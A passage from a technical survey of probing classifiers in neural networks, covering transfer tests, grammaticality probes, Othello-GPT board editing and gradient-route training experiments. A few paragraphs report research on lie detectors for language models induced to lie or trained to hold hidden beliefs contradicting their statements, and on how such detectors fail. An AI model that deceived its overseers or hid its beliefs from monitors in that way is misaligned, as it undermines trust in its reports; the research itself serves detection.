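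The results with the original phrasing are good evidence that the probes responded strongly to form. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence, because a probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would show the same recovery. Rephrasing the harmful requests as well would have tested that possibility.

### From scrambled sentences to grammatical errors

Transfer tests are more convincing when the probe is trained on crude contrasts and tested on subtle ones, because the two datasets are then less likely to share accidental cues. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on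 the last token's representation to tell the original sentences from the damaged ones.

BLiMP is a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in a single grammatical detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probe gave the correct sentence the higher score in 80–88% of pairs. The baseline, the average log probability that the model gives to the sentence's tokens, ranked 75–80% of pairs correctly. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or not, the probe's AUC was about 0.75–0.82, compared with 0.63–0.69 for the baseline.

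Grammatical sentences also tend to make more sense than ungrammatical ones, so the researchers tested the probe on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than text probability on these pairs, as expected if it mostly detects grammaticality. Without further fitting, its AUC matched or exceeded that of text probability in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, which rules out English vocabulary as an explanation. The scores in these languages were often modest, however, and for the largest model ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish.

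BLiMP's quantifier category tests where words and phrases like "each" and "at least" may occur. For example, "There was a book on the shelf" is grammatical but "There was each book on the shelf" is not. Unlike AUC, pair accuracy in the table compares sentences only within a pair.

| Model | Pair accuracy: probe | Pair accuracy: text probability | AUC: probe | AUC: text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
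| OLMo-2-7B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Averaged over the models, the probe's AUC is lower for quantifiers than for any of BLiMP's other eleven categories. On agreement between determiners and nouns ("these book"), its AUC was 0.81–0.97. Random insertions and deletions often break agreement but rarely put a quantifier where only its meaning makes it unacceptable, which may be why the probe learned less about such errors. The category tests whether a sentence uses quantifiers correctly, which is a different property from the number of quantifiers in a formula.

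### What successful transfer supports

When a linear probe works on two datasets, a single direction separates the classes in both. If the datasets share few other features, this is much better evidence that the direction corresponds to the property itself than a score on held-out data is. But testing this way cannot distinguish between properties that coincide in every dataset tested. For example, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe, because their statements are uncontroversial.

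Transfer to new data also does not show that the network uses the probe's direction. In the 13B model, a logistic regression probe fitted to both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the translations correctly. But when Marks and Tegmark shifted the representations along the probe's direction, the model's true-or-false answers moved only 7–13% of the way from one answer to the other.

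Success under some conditions is also weak evidence of success under others. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models induced by prompts to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. Every detector based on internal activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. A detector that judged these models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the procedure for verifying the beliefs had favoured ones that were readable in the reasoning.

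von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe can look good on a mixture of characters by recognising which character is speaking, and comparing answers within one character removes that cue.

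### When a probe fails on new data

A probe can fail to transfer for several reasons, and further tests can help to tell them apart. Computing the AUC on the new data, or choosing a new cut-off, shows whether only the threshold has moved. If the AUC is also poor, a single probe can be fitted to both datasets and scored on held-out examples from each. If this probe works, the datasets share a direction that the original probe missed because its fitting data contained a misleading cue, as with the pooled truth probes.

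If the pooled probe fails but separate probes succeed on each dataset, the network encodes the property differently in the two datasets. This may happen in the early layers of the 13B model, where city statements and their negations separate in opposite directions. Such a network has the information in both cases, but no single linear probe can read it in both. Alternatively, each separate probe may rely on a different surface cue, so each needs its own floor.

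When even a new probe fails, the representation may have lost the information about the property, or may hold it in a form that the probe cannot extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem rules out loss for the transformers it covers. The new inputs may also contain less of this information, as in Garg's meta-analysis experiment.

For the harmful requests, Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe, and the models were right 96–100% of the time. The researchers conclude that the probes were at fault, not the models. The models can distinguish the requests when asked, but the question may have triggered a computation that does not happen when a model processes the request alone. Probes fitted to a wider mix of harmful and harmless requests, without the question, would test whether the models encode the distinction even when they are not asked about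 it.

Purgał and colleagues did not train their encoder on typed TPTP formulas, so a quantifier probe could fail on them even if it had never relied on colons. Fitting a new probe to typed formulas with varying numbers of typed variables would show whether the embeddings of these formulas still contain the quantifier count.

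## Interventions: whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a property accurately along a direction that hardly affects the network's output, as one of Marks and Tegmark's truth probes did. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the representation partway through the network, run the remaining layers on the changed representation, and compare the new output with the original.

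One kind of intervention removes information about the property from the network and measures how much worse the network does at its task. If a language model predicts missing words just as well without information about parts of speech, it presumably did not need that information. The other kind changes the property's value and checks whether the output changes as it should for the new value. This is the more demanding test, because many kinds of damage make a network perform worse, but few produce that specific change in output.

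### Removing a direction, or editing along it

Suppose a linear probe reads a property from $w^\top h$. Let $u = w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the same direction with length 1. The projection

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ and keeps everything perpendicular to it. Afterwards $u^\top h' = 0$ for every input, so the probe gives the same answer to all of them. To set the component to a chosen value $c$ instead, one uses

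$$h'' = h + (c - u^\top h)\,u .$$

Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u^\top h = 2$. Removal gives $(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, and the probe's sum is now $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$. Suppose a positive sum means that a formula contains an implication. Setting $c = -2$ instead changes the vector to $(-0.4, -2.2)$ and the probe's answer from "yes" to an equally confident "no".

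Zero is not always a neutral value. If the component is around 5 for formulas with an implication and around 3 for those without, setting it to 0 puts every formula further towards "no" than any real formula is. Setting it to the mean, 4, avoids this.

### Amnesic probing

One projection rarely removes a whole property, because other directions may encode it too. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech to BERT's representations, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe beat the majority baseline. Then they passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

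A property with many values takes many rounds to remove, and removing that many directions could harm BERT whatever information they held. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. Removing part of speech harmed BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries, which probes could also read well, did almost no harm. They concluded that a high probing score does not mean that the network uses the property for its main task.

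The random control accounts for the number of directions removed but not for how much the representations vary along them. A random direction usually has about average variance. If a probe's direction has much higher variance, removing that direction disturbs the later layers more, even if they don't use the property.

Removing one property can also remove others. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) set up conditions that strongly favoured a probe relying only on the target property, but the fitted probe still gave some weight to other features. A small example shows why a support vector machine does this. Let the first coordinate be $+1$ if a formula contains an implication and $-1$ if it does not, and let the second do the same for conjunction. Suppose the two connectives always occur together in the fitting data, so every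 vector is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$.

The weights $(1, 0)$ classify these formulas with zero loss, using implication alone. The weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ also give zero loss, and their squared length is ½ instead of 1, so the machine learns them instead. Projecting out this direction turns both vectors into $(0, 0)$. A network that used only conjunction would then fail, which would wrongly suggest that it needed implication. Comparing this result with the effect of removing a random direction would not expose the mistake.

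This could easily happen with the formula encoders of Purgał and colleagues, because their typical positive examples of modus ponens contain both implication and conjunction. If someone removed implication from the embeddings and the modus ponens classifier then failed, it might have failed because information about conjunction was lost too.

### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, the state of the board is a property that a program can label exactly and researchers can edit one square at a time. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the state of the board.

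In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The model has eight layers and 512 coordinates, and each of the 60 playable squares is one token. The training data contained no boards or rules, and the tokens did not indicate which squares are neighbours.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of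 the time in tests that included the missing opening.

Li and colleagues next probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4% on the network trained on random games, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

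### Whose disc it is, not which colour

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network but relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc's label therefore swaps after every turn unless the move flipped the disc, because then its colour and the player to move both change. This relabelling, which Lee and colleagues cite in their survey, raised the linear probe's accuracy to about 99% in the middle and later layers.

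Simple arithmetic shows how the labels can make so much difference. Write $s = +1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, $p = +1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is, and $m = +1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". Then

$$m = s\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = m\,p .$$

The colour $s$ is the product of $m$ and $p$. If the network stores $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, no weighted sum of them can compute $s$. When all combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, $s$ is uncorrelated with both, so a fitted linear probe gives them no weight and does no better than chance at predicting the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

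This account also roughly predicts the linear probe's accuracy. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would be right about 76% of the time (0.53 + 0.47/2), and the linear colour probes in both studies reached 75–80%. These probes may therefore have detected little more than which squares were empty.

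Working out whether a square is empty takes almost no computation, because a square stops being empty once someone plays there. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, which copies information between positions in the sequence. Some attention heads copied only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" encoding.

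Much of the rest of the board is also predictable without working out which discs have flipped. Garg computed a floor from features that record whether anyone has played on a square, which player did and how long ago. These features describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The table compares this floor with probes Garg fitted to the original network.

| What the probe predicts | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Probe with hidden layers |
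|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear colour probe scores below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92% of the headroom, the range between the floor and a perfect score. The nonlinear colour probe recovers only 45%, but Garg fitted it to only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues used more data, and their best colour probe was 98.3% accurate. That would be about 91% of the headroom above Garg's floor, if the test positions are comparable.

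### Editing the board

Decoding the board does not show that the network consults it when predicting a move. Li and colleagues tested this by changing one square at a time. They held the probe fixed and adjusted the representation $x$ by gradient descent,

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x},$$

where $p$ is the probe, $B'$ is the board with one square changed, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss for that board and $\alpha$ is the step size. This continued until the probe read the new board. If the network uses the board, its predictions should then be the legal moves on $B'$, even though the game it received led to a different position.

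They scored each edit by comparing the $N$ legal moves on the changed board with the network's $N$ most probable moves. The score was the number of illegal moves among the network's $N$ plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues used the same score but a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
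|---|---|---|
| Change a square, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move among the top $N$ takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means the network predicted exactly the right set of moves on at least 94% of the edited boards.

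These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board. Random damage might well change the predictions, but it is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a chosen position. The results on unreachable boards also rule out a simple form of memorisation, since no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards.

Nanda and colleagues found another usable direction, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc lowered the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing the square directly has a stronger effect, so the network probably relies only partly on this information.

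The network does not always appear to need the whole board to find legal moves. From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves was sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty, the network may also use a simpler method. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.11, so the network may have two ways of finding legal moves and use both.

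### How robust the board is

The edited network was trained on random games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared it with one trained on championship games, using only the networks' outputs. Their compression test takes two different move sequences that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal on only one of them. They also had the networks play whole games with some of their moves replaced by random legal ones.

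| Training games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid games, 1% of moves replaced | Valid games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

When none of their moves were replaced, both networks played valid games every time, so in this test the championship network failed only after moves it had not chosen. However, about 5% of its top predictions were illegal in championship games it had not trained on.

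The compression score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. The test counts a continuation as rejected if any move in it has a probability below 1%, and the network fails if it disagrees on even one of 30 sampled continuations. A network trained on championship games predicts what good players do, and different openings may reveal different styles of play, so it could reasonably assign different probabilities to moves on the same board. The failures after moves were replaced are harder to explain this way, because the network then made illegal moves.

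Vafa and colleagues present this as a difference that existing tests, including probes, had missed, but the probe scores did differ. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4% per square on the championship network, or about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one on the other network. An accuracy above 90% per square can therefore still be far from a complete board.

They found the same fragility in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. For the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and 99% of the network's own routes were valid. When they replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid.

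Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on Othello uses the board position when it learns a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games and checked whether new games that led to the same board received the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. Earlier training on Othello raised the scores of the other four architectures, with Mamba's rising from 0.30 to 0.68. But it also made all five architectures more likely to give different boards the same prediction, especially boards with the same legal moves.

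In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board. When a Mamba network output the wrong board, that board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They suggest that networks recover only "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

The edits show that a frozen network uses its representation of the board for the task it learned. The later experiments don't contradict this, because they retrain the network on a different task, where it may not reuse that representation. Anyone who claims that Othello-GPT has a model of its world therefore has to specify which uses of the board the claim covers.

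### Othello since 2025

More recent studies have looked at how the network uses the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted small decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from the board state. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance. One such neuron might respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal.

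They then switched off the neurons that matched one such pattern. For moves to squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore describe part of what the neurons contribute. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that their trees miss other mechanisms.

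In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that did not depend on fitting a probe. They trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and Llama-2, on Othello games and looked for a linear map that would align one model's final-layer representations with another's. The aligned representations were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probe results. But the final layers could match simply because they feed directly into the next-move prediction and all the models had learned to predict the same kind of moves. The alignment also does not test whether a model uses the board.

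Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), by contrast, include edits in *MetaOthello*. They trained single transformers on mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They fitted a separate board probe for each game, then used the ordinary Othello probe to edit boards in the variant. These edits worked almost as well as those made with the variant's own probe, so the network apparently uses much the same representation of the board for both games.

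The directions of the two probes were only moderately similar, with an average cosine of about 0.67. If the network reads a square along a unit vector $v$ and the edit adds $\gamma u$, where $u$ is also a unit vector, the network's reading changes by

$$v^\top(\gamma u) = \gamma\,\cos(u, v).$$

At a cosine of 0.67, the edit has two-thirds of its full effect, and a larger $\gamma$ makes up the difference. So a successful edit does not show that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and note that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

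They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move tokens. The probe directions for the two versions were nearly orthogonal at first, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, but after a rotation to align them, the similarity rose to 0.98. Random directions aligned in the same way reached 0.68. The researchers then gave the network ordinary games and applied a single rotation to its representations at one layer. When they did this at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly.

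### Probe scores and behaviour in language models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 32 openly available transformers, syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar. If better-encoded syntax led to better use of syntax, models with higher syntax probe scores should have done better on these tests.

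This result is a reason not to substitute a probe score for testing what a model can do. It is weaker evidence about any single model, because the study compares models without changing their representations. A model might depend heavily on the syntax that a probe reads, while differences between models come from something else, such as how reliably later layers apply that syntax.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, changed the representations of one model and asked which parts of a successful probe matter. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements along with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used the truth probe from *Truth is universal*. To break the probe's direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

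$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the features that lined up best with the probe were not among those with the most influence on the model's choice.

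Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings reversed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 reversed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6% of answers, and removing random features reversed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%.

It is not surprising that the shared features had more effect, because they were selected only if the answer was sensitive to them. It is more informative that features with a strong influence on the probe had so little influence on the model. The gap was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used for ranking, where the shared features reversed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features reversed 8.5%.

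One reason for the mismatch is that $w^\top d_i$ leaves out how active a feature is. Suppose one feature has $w^\top d_i = 5$ but an activity of 0.01, and another has $w^\top d_i = 1$ and an activity of 3. The first contributes 0.05 to the probe's output and the second contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by activity as well as direction, removing 16 of them reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe.

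The interventions also did not make the model more honest. Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features pushed the model towards saying "True" regardless of whether the statement was true.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition separates a representation from a mere correlate. A map, for example, can show a river in the wrong place and mislead someone who relies on it.

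Othello-GPT meets all three conditions fairly clearly. Probes recover the board from the network's activations, and editing the encoded board changes the predicted moves. After an edit, the activations indicate a board that differs from the one in the game, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on the false board. This misrepresentation is artificial, however, so it would be good to have natural cases too, in which the network gets a square wrong without any edit and makes exactly the illegal move expected from that mistake.

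Probes show that Purgał and colleagues' embeddings contain information about connectives and quantifier counts, but there is no evidence that the network uses it. This could be tested, because the encoder was trained together with classifiers for properties such as well-formedness. One could edit the direction for implication and check whether the modus ponens classifier changed its answers accordingly.

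### When an intervention changes nothing

An intervention may have no effect on the output because the network does not use the property, or because the network has more than one copy of it. For example, let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let the representation be $(z, z)$, and let the network output the sign of the sum of the two coordinates. Removing either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other coordinate is still $z$. If each test counted as proof that a coordinate was irrelevant, one would conclude that the network does not use $z$, although it uses nothing else. Removing both coordinates shows that the network does use $z$, because the sum is then always $0$ and the output no longer depends on $z$.

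A transformer may hold copies of the same information in different layers or at different positions in the sequence. When Li and colleagues edited a square at one layer of Othello-GPT, the probe at the next layer often read the original board again, because attention had brought back information from earlier moves that the edit had not changed. They therefore had to repeat the edit at each following layer. If they had edited only one layer, they could easily have concluded that the network does not use the board.

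Amnesic probing deals with some of this redundancy by removing directions until no linear probe succeeds, but only at the layer where it is applied, and only for information in linear form. The restriction to linear form could mislead in Othello-GPT, where a linear probe for black and white discs finds almost nothing beyond which squares are empty. Removing what the probe finds might barely affect the network's information about who owns each disc. The network could then go on predicting legal moves, and one might wrongly conclude that it does not use the colours of the discs. The appropriate test would be to remove "mine" and "yours", because a linear probe can read the board with those labels.

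## Training experiments: why networks retain properties no label asked for

Editing a finished network can show whether it uses a property, but not why training left it there. To study why, researchers change part of the training, train the network again and probe both versions for the property. They can change the data so that the property no longer helps with the task, add or remove tasks, or block part of the gradient, the set of derivatives that determines how each training step adjusts the weights.

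### Early experiments: tense, shape and colour

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one encoder only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help the encoder choose an answer. They trained a second encoder on equally many ordinary pairs and ran Conneau and colleagues' tense test on both. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones. The table gives probe accuracies for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

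| Starting word vectors | Probed property | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Pretrained | Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Pretrained | Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Random | Tense | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Random | Number of the subject | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Random | Number of the object | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference, but starting from random word vectors had a large effect, so much of the information about tense had come from the earlier training of the word vectors. However, the rules for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89% of the time, so the encoder was probably still trained on some present-tense verbs.

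An artificial version of the task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated pairs of strings of the letters a and b, and counted the second string as following from the first if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the c with accuracy far above chance. When the researchers shrank the LSTM from 600 units to 10, it did the task as well as before, but the probes became less accurate. Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of why irrelevant properties survive. This would also fit the drop in probe scores when Purgał and colleagues projected their formula embeddings to fewer coordinates.

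These comparisons are between trained networks, so they do not show whether training made the property easier or harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image classifiers before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each network learned to classify only one of these three properties. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Training made the target property easier to decode (unless its score was already perfect) and the other two harder, though they stayed above chance.

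Training did not always make a property easier to decode, even when the property predicted the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, training favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than it had been with random weights. Training always favoured the property that had been easier to decode beforehand.

Another of their experiments used 32-bit inputs. Sixteen bits carried an easy property that a weighted sum could extract, and the other sixteen carried a hard one that required an exclusive or, which tests whether bits differ. The hard property matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied more on the easy property even when that one matched only 80% of the time. Probes could read the hard property only when the network was relying on it, but they could read single input bits with about 80% accuracy even when those bits were no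 use for predicting the label. For probes on formulas, this suggests that networks can retain connectives, which are present in the input, much more easily than provability, which they would have to compute.

Neither 2020 paper identified which part of the training signal had strengthened or preserved a property. Identifying it requires a method for splitting up the gradient.

### Three routes for the training signal

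A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, informally define a feature as useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. In Othello, for example, the owner of a disc is a useless feature if flipping that disc would not change the set of legal moves, though it can become useful a turn later.

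They consider one representation $r$, at layer $k$ and position $i$. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with $r$ treated as a constant, so that no gradient flows back through it. The full gradient then splits into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_j L_j = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\big(L_i - L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\sum_{j\ne i}\big(L_j - L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\sum_j L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}} .$$

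The direct part improves $r$ for the prediction at its own position. The pre-cached part improves $r$ for later positions, which can copy information from it through attention. The shared part changes $r$ without passing through it. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops at one position tends to appear at others.

A network with a single weight $\theta$ illustrates all three gradients. Let position 1 compute $r_1 = \theta$ and position 2 compute $r_2 = 2\theta$. The first prediction is $r_1$, with a target of 0. The second is $r_1 + r_2$, with a target of 3, and each loss is half the squared error. Start at $\theta = 0$. The first prediction is already correct, so the direct gradient is 0. The second is too low by 3, which gives a gradient of −3 through $r_1$ (pre-cached) and −6 through $r_2$ (shared). Both are negative, so gradient descent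 increases $\theta$ and moves $r_1$ away from 0, even though the first prediction was already correct.

### Removing two of the routes

Researchers can test whether these routes matter by changing training in two ways. Myopic training, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes pre-caching by blocking gradients from the loss at one position to the representations at earlier positions. Untied training uses one set of weights for the first $m$ positions and another for the rest.

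Rofin and colleagues applied both to two-layer transformers on two small tasks. In Majority, the model receives ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of the most frequent one (or a mixture if several tied). In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed an "A". They probed for "the most frequent token so far" in the first task and "the previous token is A" in the second. Neither feature helps predict the next token during the first half, because the next token there is random.

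In both tasks, the first-half probes did worst when the model was myopic and untied. Restoring either route improved their performance. With neither route, the information the probes could still read cannot have been there to help a later prediction, so it had presumably passed through from the input. The next table gives the models' accuracy on the first token of the second half, where the answer starts to matter.

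| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The second task needs two steps. The first layer has to mark every token that follows an "A", and the second has to count the marked tokens. A mark doesn't improve the prediction at its own position, so a myopic model gets no training signal to produce it, and the second layer has no marks to count. Majority needs only one step, which the model can learn at the position where it gives the answer.

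In Conditioned Majority, untying the weights without blocking pre-caching unexpectedly raised the probe's score above the ordinary model's. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model had learned a less robust shortcut through its shared weights. A retrained network may therefore solve the task differently, in which case removing the route is not the only cause of a change in probe score.

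### Othello and children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributed to a feature during ordinary training. They trained a network to its final weights $\theta^*$, fitted a linear probe $w$, then repeated the whole run with the same random seed and data order. At each step they computed the mismatch between the current and the final reading,

$$R = \tfrac12\big(w^\top r_\theta - w^\top r_{\theta^*}\big)^2 ,$$

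and the influence of each gradient part $G$, which is the inner product of $\nabla_\theta R$ and $G$. A positive influence means that a training step along that part brings the feature closer to its final form.

In the one-weight network, training ends at $\theta^* = 0.9$. At the start, the slope of $R$ is −0.9, so the influences on $r_1$ are 0 (direct), 2.7 (pre-cached) and 5.4 (shared). By $\theta = 0.5$, the direct influence has fallen to −0.2, because the first prediction would be better with $\theta$ back at 0.

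The Othello experiment used a six-layer network trained on random games. It compared squares whose owner affected the legal moves with squares whose owner had no effect on them. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the influences summed over training.

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
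| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct route did not clearly help the network represent useless squares, which it seems to have learned to represent mostly through shared weights. Probes read these squares less accurately than useful ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves, because the strongest signal for distinguishing such boards is missing. However, the intervals come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn.

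A myopic Othello network represented the board much less clearly than an ordinary one. It also never learned to predict moves as well, so the weaker board representation could have caused the worse predictions, or both could have resulted from failed training.

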